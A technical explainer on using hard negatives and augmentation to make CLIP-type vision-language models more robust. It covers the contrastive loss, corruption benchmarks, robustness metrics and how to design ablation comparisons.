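# Hard Negatives and Data Augmentation for Robust Vision-Language Models

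## What hard negatives are and why they might make a model more robust

A vision-language model takes images and text together, either to score how well they match or to generate text. The best-known scoring model is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, which means labeling photographs by comparing them with a list of class names, without any training on that particular task. Models built like CLIP also process images in larger systems that answer questions about pictures.

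A hard negative is an image or caption that does not match its partner but is similar enough to be mistaken for a match. For a photograph of a brown dog holding a white frisbee, the caption "A plate of noodles" is wrong and easy to reject. "A white dog running after a brown frisbee", an example from *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024), is also wrong, but it shares most of its words with the correct caption. Researchers train models on such examples hoping the models will rely more on the content of an image and less on superficial cues.

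Researchers often describe the hoped-for result of training with hard negatives as robustness, but the word covers several different abilities, and improving one may not improve the others. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP-type encoders of modest size, partly because training from scratch is expensive. The results may not carry over to much larger models that generate text.

### How a CLIP-type model learns

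A CLIP-type model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector with a fixed number of entries, and scales that vector to length 1. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1.

Training works on batches of *N* images with their *N* captions. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. The matching pairs are those with $i=j$, and every other combination in the batch counts as a negative. As Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, explain, the aim is to give matching pairs similar embeddings and mismatched pairs different ones. The contrastive loss that does this, InfoNCE, has two halves. One half picks the right caption for each image:

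$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image→text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The other half picks the right image for each caption, so the indices in the denominator change places:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text→image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

The full loss is the average of the two. Each fraction is the softmax weight of the correct match, meaning its share of the total after each score is divided by $\tau$ and exponentiated. As that share approaches 1, the loss for the pair approaches 0.

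The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity, and a high one flattens them. CLIP learns its own temperature, which starts at 0.07 and converges to 0.01, according to Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. (SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, uses a yes-or-no loss on each pair separately. Its captions don't compete for shares of a total, so the arithmetic below does not apply to it.)

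### One image and three captions

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its true caption, 0.28 with a hard negative and 0.10 with a random caption. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.01 gives 30, 28 and 10. Relative to the true caption, the exponentials are 1, $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ and $e^{-20}\approx0.000000002$. These add up to about 1.135, so the hard negative's share is 0.135/1.135, or 12%.

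| Caption | Similarity | Softmax weight at τ = 0.01 | Softmax weight at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True caption | 0.30 | 88% | 55% |
| Hard negative | 0.28 | 12% | 42% |
| Random caption | 0.10 | 0.0000002% | 3% |

The weights matter because they set the size of the training signal. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each similarity:

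$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{p_{ij}}{\tau}\quad (j\neq i),\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\neq i}p_{ik}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the softmax weight of caption *j* for image *i*. In the example, the push on the hard negative is about 11.9, and the push on the random caption is about 66 million times smaller. The pull on the true caption equals the sum of the pushes on the wrong ones, so without the hard negative the pull nearly disappears too, and the model learns almost nothing from this image.

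Adding more random captions barely helps. CLIP's batches hold 32,768 pairs, and if all 32,767 other captions scored 0.10, their combined weight would still be less than 0.01%. In a real batch, some captions will score higher by chance. At a temperature of 0.07, the same 32,767 captions would together outweigh the single hard negative by about 2,500 to one.

A gap of about 0.02 is realistic. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, Lee (2025) changed one word at a time in human captions and measured how far the similarity fell. For ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, the average drop was 0.024. Changing an object lowered the similarity by 0.037, a colour by 0.015 and a number by only 0.004. If the false caption were compared only with the true one, at a temperature of 0.01, these three gaps would give it 2%, 18% and 40% of the weight. Sometimes the false caption scores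 higher than the true one. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, CLIP gave "brown grass" 0.236 and the false "blue grass" 0.240, which would put 60% of the weight on the false caption.

An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, supports the role of temperature. They trained a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16 for one more pass over about three million pairs. At a temperature of 0.07, its average zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets fell from 61.82% to 57.90%, and at 0.01 it rose to 62.90%. Their explanation is that the higher temperature keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already separates, which disturbs what it had learned, while the lower one leaves those pairs alone and corrects the few hard ones. But the gain is about one point, and it came from the hard negatives that happened to be in ordinary batches. Wang and Liu warn,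 however, that at extremely small temperatures the loss depends only on the nearest one or two negatives, and performance suffers badly.

### Negatives, positives and mistakes in between

In the arithmetic above, "hard" means "high similarity". *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) defines it that way, by cosine similarity to the image or text on the other side of the pair. However, the captions most similar to an image include some that are true of it. If two people photograph dogs on a beach, the caption of one photograph may also fit the other, but the loss treats that pair as a mismatch. A matching pair that is labelled as a mismatch in training is called a false negative. If such a caption also scores 0.30, it takes half of the softmax weight, four times as much as the genuine hard negative in the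 example. Any method that searches for harder negatives therefore risks collecting false ones, which the loss penalizes most.

A hard positive is a slightly reworded caption that still matches the image. For example, Kamath and colleagues change "a brown dog holding" to "a brown dog grasping", and the caption stays true. Training needs hard positives because if every edited caption in the training data is false, a model can lower its loss by learning that edited captions are false. A model that learns this rule will also give lower scores to harmless rewordings.

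Hard negatives also differ from positive augmentation, which changes an image or text while keeping its meaning, usually by cropping or paraphrasing. A random crop was the only image augmentation in CLIP's original training. Positive augmentation trains the model to place a cropped photo of a dog near the caption "a dog", while a negative trains it to move a mismatched image and caption apart. The most direct way to prepare a model for blur is to blur some training photographs and keep their captions, which is positive augmentation. If an experiment adds blurred positives and hard negatives at the same time, it cannot show which produced the gain.

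Researchers can find hard negatives by searching a dataset for items that lie close together, or make them by editing captions, generating images or combining embeddings. *RePair* (2026) divides earlier work in roughly this way, and its group of synthetic examples includes both false captions and the paraphrases that serve as hard positives. Found negatives are real photographs and sentences, but a dataset may contain few good ones, and some will be false negatives. Making negatives lets the researcher decide exactly what changes, but an edit can leave traces, such as odd grammar, or accidentally preserve the meaning. A made caption has no image of its own, so it normally enters only the image-to-text half of the loss, as one more term in the denominator.

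### Five abilities under one name

Corruption is non-adversarial damage to an input, meaning that nobody chose it to fool a particular model. Examples include noise, blur, compression, occlusion and typing errors. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) simulated a mild version of the effect of photographing through frosted glass. The scores of nine text-generating models on a multiple-choice test about images fell by about eight percentage points on average.

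A natural distribution shift is a change in the kind of image, such as from photographs of birds to pencil sketches of birds, without added damage. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) contrasts natural shifts, which arise from things like lighting or location, with synthetic shifts, which are made by altering an existing test set by computer.

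An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an input that an attacker computes to make the model fail. For a photograph of a dog, the attacker looks for the pixel changes that raise the classification loss the most, under a cap on how much any pixel may change. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) give 1/255 of the pixel range as a typical cap, which is far too little for a person to notice. They also warn that "robust finetuning" in this literature usually refers to distribution shift rather than attacks.

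Researchers also use compositional tests to measure how well a model tells similar captions apart. These tests check whether it can identify which attribute, object or relation belongs where. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) cites a case in which CLIP was given a picture of an eggplant and a lemon and scored the caption "a purple lemon" higher than "a yellow lemon". The picture did contain purple and a lemon, but the purple object was the eggplant.

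Invariance to rewording is nearly the opposite. When the words change but the meaning doesn't, the score should hardly change. A search for "a dog on a sofa" should return the same pictures as one for "A dog on a sofa." with a capital letter and a full stop. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) found that the encoders react disproportionately to such trivial edits of punctuation and casing, and that paraphrases and cuts to the sentence structure change search rankings the most.

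These abilities do come apart when people measure them side by side. In the tests by Lee, paraphrases moved the scores of CLIP ViT-B/16 by only 0.008 on average, a third of the drop for a false word. A base-sized SigLIP model moved by 0.055 under paraphrase and ranked the true caption above the false one just 47% of the time. (A result below chance from a model that does well elsewhere is odd, and worth a second measurement.)

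*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored lower than its ImageNet-trained counterpart on ImageNet itself (66.94% against 84.20%) but higher on sketches (48.47% against 38.10%). Under synthetic damage and attacks, the CLIP models did worse than the classifiers by 11.8% on average, so a test on sketches alone would have made CLIP look like the more robust model. CLIP's good result on natural shifts such as sketches may also be partly due to overlap between its training data and the test images.

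### Two hypotheses about what the negatives do

The case for hard negatives rests on two separate ideas, and they concern different parts of the model.

The first argument is that near-miss pairs force a model to represent objects, attributes and relations. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) supported this by shuffling the words of the captions in two standard image-search datasets. Most models lost only a little accuracy. Evidently a model can find the right picture without using word order, because few other pictures have a caption with the same words. The contrastive loss sets the same kind of task, so it does little to make a model learn more than which words go with a picture.

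A near-miss caption removes that shortcut. A text encoder that ignores word order gives "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" the same embedding, so the true caption's share can never exceed one half, and the loss for that image can never fall below $\ln 2\approx0.69$. To reduce the loss further, the encoder has to register word order or some other sign that the second caption is fake. NegCLIP, the model the group trained this way, improved on compositional tests. *No Hard Negatives Required* argues that the negatives are unnecessary and trains on noun phrases from ordinary captions instead.

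The second hypothesis concerns content-destroying negatives, which are images altered so that their objects are lost but their texture or corruption remains, such as a square filled with a dog's fur and no dog. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) reasoned that if training pushes a photograph away from its own texture, the encoder must find features that the photograph shares with its positive partner but not with the texture, such as shape. These negatives are also hard as measured by similarity. In a trained image model, the average similarity was 0.35 between a photograph and its texture version, and practically zero between a photograph and a random other one.

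Their experiments started from texture and used image-only networks. Extending the idea to damaged images is a reasonable guess, but it needs evidence from models that also handle text. If a noisy photograph and a noisy image without any object form a negative pair, the encoder can't use the noise to distinguish them, so it should learn to give noise less importance.

Even if the first hypothesis is right, and near-miss training makes the true caption beat the false one on every clean photograph, it doesn't follow that the model will do better on blurred photographs. If the training data contain no blurred images, the loss doesn't depend on their embeddings. An image encoder could match the trained one on every clean picture, produce meaningless embeddings for every blurred one, and have the same training loss. Real encoders are smoother than that, so blurred images might benefit somewhat,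 but this isn't guaranteed. Much of the effect of training on edited captions also falls on the text encoder, and if only the text encoder changes, the embedding of a blurred photograph stays the same. Nor does robustness to blur imply sensitivity to word order, since a model that ignores word order may still distinguish blurred dogs from blurred cars.

The worked example even gives a reason for pessimism about robustness to blur. If blur lowers the true caption's similarity by 0.03 and leaves the other two unchanged, the true caption scores 0.27 and loses to the hard negative at 0.28, though it still easily beats the random caption at 0.10. Near-miss distinctions have the thinnest margins, and they often depend on details that blur removes early, such as a small object or the position of a hand. So a model could gain a good deal on clean compositional tests, lose much of that gain on blurred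 images, and label those images no better than before. Content-destroying negatives are a more natural candidate for improving robustness to blur because they act on the image encoder directly. Blur removes fine texture first, so an encoder that relies on shape keeps more of the information it uses.

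## Choosing a corruption test and a fair comparison

Testing whether hard negatives make a model more robust to damaged inputs requires a controlled way to damage the inputs and other models to compare with, and the choice of either can change the conclusion.

### How a corruption test works

Most corruption tests follow the design of ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each image therefore has 75 corrupted versions, all with the same label as the original. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, so it takes less compute to run.

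Since only the damage differs, it must be the cause of any fall in accuracy. The design works as long as the object is still recognizable. At severity 5 it often isn't, so the test suite *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, and ask researchers who do it to say so, because a network can learn to cope with one kind of damage without becoming more robust in general. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. Nobody can follow the rule completely with CLIP-type models, because photographs from the web are already full of compression and blur. But researchers control the fine-tuning data, and they can test on a different family of corruptions from the one they trained on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes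 two alternatives to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C̄ uses corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-3DCC uses the 3D geometry of the scene to make effects such as fog more realistic.

### Measuring the loss

Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on clean images and $A_{\text{corr}}$ for mean accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Researchers report $A_{\text{corr}}$ itself, or one of two comparisons with the clean score:

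$$\text{absolute drop}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}},\qquad \text{relative robustness}=\frac{A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

These measures can rank the same models differently. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text-generating models on multiple-choice questions about images. The figures below are for four of them.

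| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% | 11.5 | 82.8% |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0% | 51.7% | 6.3 | 89.2% |
| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 4.0 | 90.9% |
| Emu3 | 35.2% | 31.1% | 4.1 | 88.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL answers the most damaged questions correctly, but it also loses the most points of accuracy. Falcon2 answers far fewer damaged questions correctly, but it loses fewer points and keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy. The ranking of SAIL-VL and Emu3 also depends on the measure, because SAIL-VL loses more points than Emu3 but keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy.

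Someone choosing a model for blurry photographs should compare accuracy on blurry photographs, and would pick Qwen2.5-VL. Testing whether a training method protects against blur also requires measuring the drop in accuracy from clean to blurry photographs. If a method raises both accuracies by three points, the model has improved, but blur still lowers its accuracy by as much as before.

Relative robustness has a further problem, which is that a model that ignores the image loses nothing when the image is damaged. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran each model without any image and divided the drop by the benefit the model got from seeing one. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from academic subjects, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with images and 24.4% without. The worst corruptions cost it 7.4 points. Its relative robustness is then 77%, which sounds tolerable, but the damage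 removed 104% of the benefit of having an image. (This matters less on ImageNet-C, where a random guess among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time.)

Studies of image classifiers often report mean corruption error, or mCE, instead. For each corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

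$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

They then average over the 15 corruptions. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, but a low mCE can still come mostly from a low clean error. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, clean error fell by 45%, from 43.5% to 23.9%, while mCE fell by only 23%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's clean error from its corruption error, robustness seemed to decline slightly.

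The order of averaging also affects relative robustness, the ratio of corrupted to clean score. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), Sun, Zhan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL scores 46.6% on clean reasoning questions and 40.2% on corrupted ones, with a relative robustness of 89.9%. Dividing 40.2 by 46.6 gives 86.3%, so presumably they calculated the ratio for each question set and then averaged. This 3.6-point gap is as large as many reported gains, so a paper should give the clean and corrupted scores along with any ratio.

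### Why visible severity is a poor guide

VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026, gives good reason to doubt that damage which looks worse to a person is also harder for a model. It has 49 types of alteration, of which 42 come in low, middle and high severity and seven are on-or-off changes such as flipping the image, making 133 settings in total. The main results cover nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 532 questions from MMMU-Pro and 869 from MMBench, a more visual test. Having the image raised scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

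Here are the average drops on MMBench for the three Qwen models, in percentage points:

| Damage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by interpolation | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Heavy JPEG compression is easy to notice but lowers these models' scores by almost nothing. Across all nine models, darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points, compared with about 8 for mild glass blur. High-severity enlargement was the worst setting for all nine models on MMBench, with drops of 26 to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points.

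Part of the explanation is that severity has no common unit. It is a setting in the program that corrupts the image, such as a JPEG quality of 80, 50 or 20, so "low" blur is not necessarily equivalent to "low" noise. Saxena and colleagues also suggest that performance drops because the models process an image as a grid of small patches. Stretching or scrambling the image changes what is inside each patch, whereas darkening it leaves the layout unchanged. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't test it.

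The reversed order for glass blur needs a different explanation. The effect scrambles nearby pixels and smooths the result, and the only setting listed for it is the amount of smoothing. Perhaps more smoothing hides the scrambling. The enlargement result is also odd, since an enlarged picture should contain all the original detail. It may be due as much to how these systems resize or divide up very large images as to weaknesses in their vision.

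Saxena and colleagues found that a milder level of a corruption did more harm than a stronger one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Some of this, especially on MMMU-Pro, is probably chance. Low-severity corruption there changed 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right. With 532 questions, that implies a standard error of about 0.9 points on a single accuracy drop, and the average drop grew by only about 0.5 points from low to middle severity. Chance is a less likely explanation for the glass blur result, because low severity did more harm than high in all four model families on MMBench.

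Changes that people barely notice can also alter a model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. For five open models, at least one of these shifts changed the answer on 11% to 24% of the images. A two-pixel shift changed one model's answer about whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies.

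### When accuracy hides the damage

Sui and colleagues built BENCH-C to assess more than the final answer. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and kept 849, favouring those where three small models' answers changed as the corruption became more severe. They then applied 19 corruption types at five severities. Their main finding is that mild corruption can raise accuracy while worsening the probability distribution over the answer options.

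Accuracy can rise while the distribution gets worse if blur corrects a few answers but lowers the model's confidence in many that stay right. This can be measured by the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence has a gap of 0.1. If blur lowers the confidence to 60%, the answer is still right but the gap grows to 0.4. If blur replaces a wrong answer at 60% confidence with the right one at 40%, accuracy rises but the gap stays at 0.6. Sui and colleagues' score is the reduction in this gap, minus a penalty if the model becomes more confident as the gap grows or less confident as it shrinks.

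In their data, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong when the input was damaged, and 4.8% went from wrong to right. All 13 models lost accuracy on average, so the gains were limited to particular settings. Selecting fragile questions also makes these rates higher than they would be in ordinary use. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a photograph is blurred, but this score penalizes it whenever the answer stays right.

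These results seem to conflict with *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which describes vision-language models as "fairly robust to many common corruptions", presumably because their training data already contain such damage. The paper takes this claim from earlier studies and does not set out to test it. Its own experiment applies corruptions that affect models more, including noise, motion blur and snow, to an object-recognition task. LLaVA-NEXT fell from 94.1% to 87.3%. BLIP-2 hardly moved, from 38.0% to 38.2%, but a simple classifier trained on the features from its image encoder fell from 98.0% to 95.2%. The corruptions therefore did damage BLIP-2's image features, but its answers were too poor to show the effect.

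The statement is compatible with VLM-RobustBench if "many" is taken literally. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of low-severity corruptions lower the MMBench score by one point or less. A few lower it much more, and an average over all corruptions hides them. So a claim that a training method improves robustness should come with results for each corruption type.

### Damaged captions

Everything so far damages the image. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, damaged both sides of the pair. On the image side they used 17 methods: 16 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, plus a change of artistic style. On the text side they used 16, at three levels. From the caption "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples", for example, they made:

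- **Characters:** "An orange metal bowk strainer filled witj apples" (keyboard slips). The other five methods misread, insert, replace, swap or delete characters.
- **Words:** "An orange alloy bowl strainer filled with apples" (a synonym). The others insert, swap or delete words, or add punctuation.
- **Sentences:** "There are apples in an orange metal bowl strainer" (active style). The others make the caption formal, casual or passive, or translate it into another language and back.

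A small edit to a caption can make it false, a problem that mostly doesn't arise when corrupting images. Qiu and colleagues used a separate language model to score how close each edited caption was in meaning to the original. If the score was too low, they tried again up to 100 times before dropping the caption. The check isn't strict. One of their examples inserts the word "old" before "orange metal bowl strainer", which may not be true of the picture. Such a caption is close to being a hard negative, so a model may be right to score it lower.

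In the search tests, zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption for most models, and typing errors did more harm than changes to words or sentences. Glass blur was among the mildest corruptions, though it was among the most harmful in VLM-RobustBench. The two studies used different models and set their severity levels separately, so results for glass blur in one may not carry over to the other.

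Their figures for CLIP before and after fine-tuning for search are the strongest argument for a separate text test. The score adds the percentage of queries with a correct result in the top one, five and ten, for both image-to-text and text-to-image search, so its maximum is 600. Losses are given as percentages of the clean score.

| Flickr30K | Clean | Damaged images | Damaged captions |
|---|---|---|---|
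| Untouched CLIP | 533.7 | 499.2 (−6.5%) | 492.3 (−7.8%) |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 544.3 | 499.3 (−8.3%) | 512.0 (−5.9%) |

Fine-tuning raised the clean score by 10.6 points. The gain nearly disappeared on damaged images and nearly doubled on damaged captions. On COCO, the other search dataset, fine-tuning also increased the relative loss from damage to images and reduced it for captions. Testing only images or only captions would have given the wrong idea of how fine-tuning affected robustness. The difference makes sense because training can improve one of CLIP's two encoders without improving the other.

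### The comparison a claim about negatives needs

The CLIP scores and relative losses above changed without any added hard negatives. So if a paper compares an untouched model with one fine-tuned on hard negatives, ordinary fine-tuning could explain part or all of the difference. Comparing five versions of the model, or arms, is enough to separate the main explanations.

| Arm | Rival explanation it removes |
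|---|---|
| Untouched model | The starting model was already this robust |
| Fine-tuning on the same data, without added negatives | More training, or training data closer to the test, produced the gain |
| Positive augmentation alone | Seeing damaged images or reworded captions with correct labels produced the gain |
| Negatives alone | The negatives work only with the help of augmentation |
| Both together | The negatives add nothing once a model has had augmentation |

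The untouched model matters because robustness depends heavily on the model that training starts from. Sun and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their base models. When both models in a pair answered a question correctly on the clean image, their answers to the corrupted version were either both right or both wrong 91% of the time. Methods that start from different CLIP models are therefore hard to compare.

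Plain fine-tuning often accounts for a good part of a reported gain. On SugarCrepe, a compositional test, *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives* (2023) reports scores of 73.1 for untouched CLIP, 77.2 after fine-tuning without negatives and 85.2 for the full method. Plain fine-tuning thus accounts for a third of the gain, and the rest includes the effect of new loss terms as well as the negatives. The share was larger in *SPARC*, where Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP with a quarter of each image masked. Their method raised Recall@1 (the proportion of queries whose top result is correct) from 54.1% to 70.9%, but plain fine-tuning alone reached 66.0%.

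Fine-tuning can also do harm that could be wrongly attributed to the hard negatives. *Structure-aware Contrastive Learning for Diagram Understanding of Multimodal Models* (2025), which has nearly all of these arms, reports that fine-tuning CLIP on flowcharts without hard negatives raised Recall@1 for caption retrieval from 57% to 61%, but lowered the share of queries with a correct result in the top five from 90% to 78%.

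When the claim is about corruption, positive augmentation is the most direct competitor to hard negatives. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 ImageNet photographs and their JPEG-compressed copies, without using negatives. This brought the embeddings of damaged images closer to those of the originals, while a second loss term kept zero-shot accuracy on clean images nearly unchanged. Closer embeddings don't guarantee more correct labels, so the comparison should use the same accuracy test for positive augmentation as for the other methods.

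Suppose accuracy on corrupted images is 50% for the untouched model, 54% after plain fine-tuning, 60% with augmentation, 55% with hard negatives and 60% with both. A paper that reported only the 50% for the untouched model and the 60% for both could credit its method with 10 points. But the negatives add only one point without augmentation (55 minus 54) and nothing with it (60 minus 60). If accuracy with both were 64%, the negatives would add four points on top of augmentation, and the combination would be worth using even though negatives alone add little.

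These subtractions are meaningful only if the fine-tuned arms use the same starting model, images and number of training steps. Several runs with different random seeds are also necessary, since a one-point difference may be noise. Adding negatives also increases computation, because each false caption must be encoded. A useful extra control adds the same number of random captions instead. If the model trained on those does just as well, the improvement didn't come from the negatives being hard.

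The effects of hard negatives and augmentation are hardest to separate when the negatives are themselves corrupted images. An encoder trained with noisy, object-free pictures as negatives has seen noise, even in the arm without augmentation. If that arm beats plain fine-tuning when both are tested on noisy photographs, the reason could be the contrast with object-free pictures or the exposure to noise. Comparing it with the augmentation arm helps separate these explanations only if both arms use the same noise at the same strength. Testing on corruptions that appear in none of the training images helps more.

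## Finding hard negatives in existing data

Finding hard negatives in a dataset needs a rule for which images and captions are similar enough to confuse a model. Rules that require greater similarity also select more false negatives, which are pairs treated as mismatched even though the caption fits the image.

### The hardest example in the batch

One rule, older than CLIP, is to train only on the worst offender in each batch. Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*, used a ranking loss, which requires the true caption to beat every wrong one by a margin *m*. Earlier versions of this loss added up the shortfalls over all the wrong captions. VSE++ keeps only the largest:

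$$\ell(i,c)=\max_{c'}\,[m+s(i,c')-s(i,c)]_+ +\max_{i'}\,[m+s(i',c)-s(i,c)]_+$$

Here $s(i,c)$ is the similarity of an image and its caption, $c'$ and $i'$ range over the wrong captions and images in the batch, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose the margin is 0.2, the true caption scores 0.30, one wrong caption scores 0.28 and a hundred others score 0.15. All 101 wrong captions violate the margin. The summed loss weights their gradients equally, so the hard negative gets about 1% of the total weight, whereas in VSE++ it gets all of it.

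Faghri and colleagues searched the batch and not the whole training set, partly to save computation and partly because the closest caption in the whole set may describe the image better than its own caption does. Even a small batch contains fairly hard examples. The chance that a random batch of *M* pairs has no caption from the hardest 10% for a given image is $0.9^{M-1}$, which falls below 1% at about 45 pairs. For the hardest 0.1% of captions it takes about 4,600. (The paper's figure of 6,905 corresponds to a chance of 0.1%.)

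The benefit depended on how they cropped the training images. These are the Recall@1 scores for finding the right caption on COCO:

| Training images | Sum over all negatives | Hardest negative only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre crop | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| Random crop | 43.1% | 49.0% |

Random cropping alone did not improve the score and the hardest-negative rule alone helped very little, but together they added 5.8 points. Overfitting is a likely reason, since a fixed crop gives the network the same picture every time, and the fixed-crop version did overfit on Flickr30K. With a stronger, fine-tuned image encoder, the rule raised the score from 56.0% to 64.6%.

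### Giving hard examples more weight

CLIP's contrastive loss already gives similar captions more weight. Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, increased this effect in a model called DiHT. The image-to-text half of their loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\alpha\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(n-1)\exp(\beta s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\beta s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

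The batch has *n* pairs, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour hard negatives. The weights always average 1, so they shift emphasis from easy captions to hard ones without increasing the total weight. The factor $\alpha$, which is at most 1, allows for false negatives. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary loss.

If the earlier example of one image and three captions had 99 random captions instead of one, the hard negative's share in the ordinary loss would still be 12%. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, its weight would be 5.8 and its share would rise to 44%.

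The new loss had a small effect on a large dataset. Radenovic and colleagues added it when training a ViT-B/16 model on 438 million filtered web pairs, with labels from a stronger image model as extra targets (distillation). ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 72.0%, while Recall@1 for captions on COCO rose from 60.4% to 62.0%. On a smaller, cleaner collection of 63 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.3 points and COCO recall by 5.6, although that collection includes COCO's training images.

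DiHT also did better than CLIP under natural distribution shift. When both were trained on the 63 million pairs, DiHT scored 52.8% on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and CLIP scored 38.5%. But this is weak evidence that the hard negatives helped, because accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by almost as much, from 54.6% to 67.8%, and distillation supplied 10.9 of those 13.2 points before the hard-negative loss was added.

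### When the nearest neighbour is a true match

A batch contains only what happened to be drawn. To get harder examples, researchers can search the whole dataset in advance and add each image's nearest neighbours to its batch:

$$\mathcal{N}(i)=\text{the } k \text{ images } j\neq i \text{ with the highest } \cos\big(f(I_i),f(I_j)\big)$$

Here *f* is a pretrained image encoder. Each neighbour's caption becomes a hard negative for the original image. The same search works on captions with a text encoder.

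Training on hard negatives found this way can lower a model's accuracy. In *Getting More Juice Out of Your Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried both searches on a CLIP model pretrained on only three million pairs. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.0% to 16.9% after further training with image neighbours, and to 16.7% with caption neighbours. They found that many of the retrieved captions were identical or nearly identical to the original, which is common in web data.

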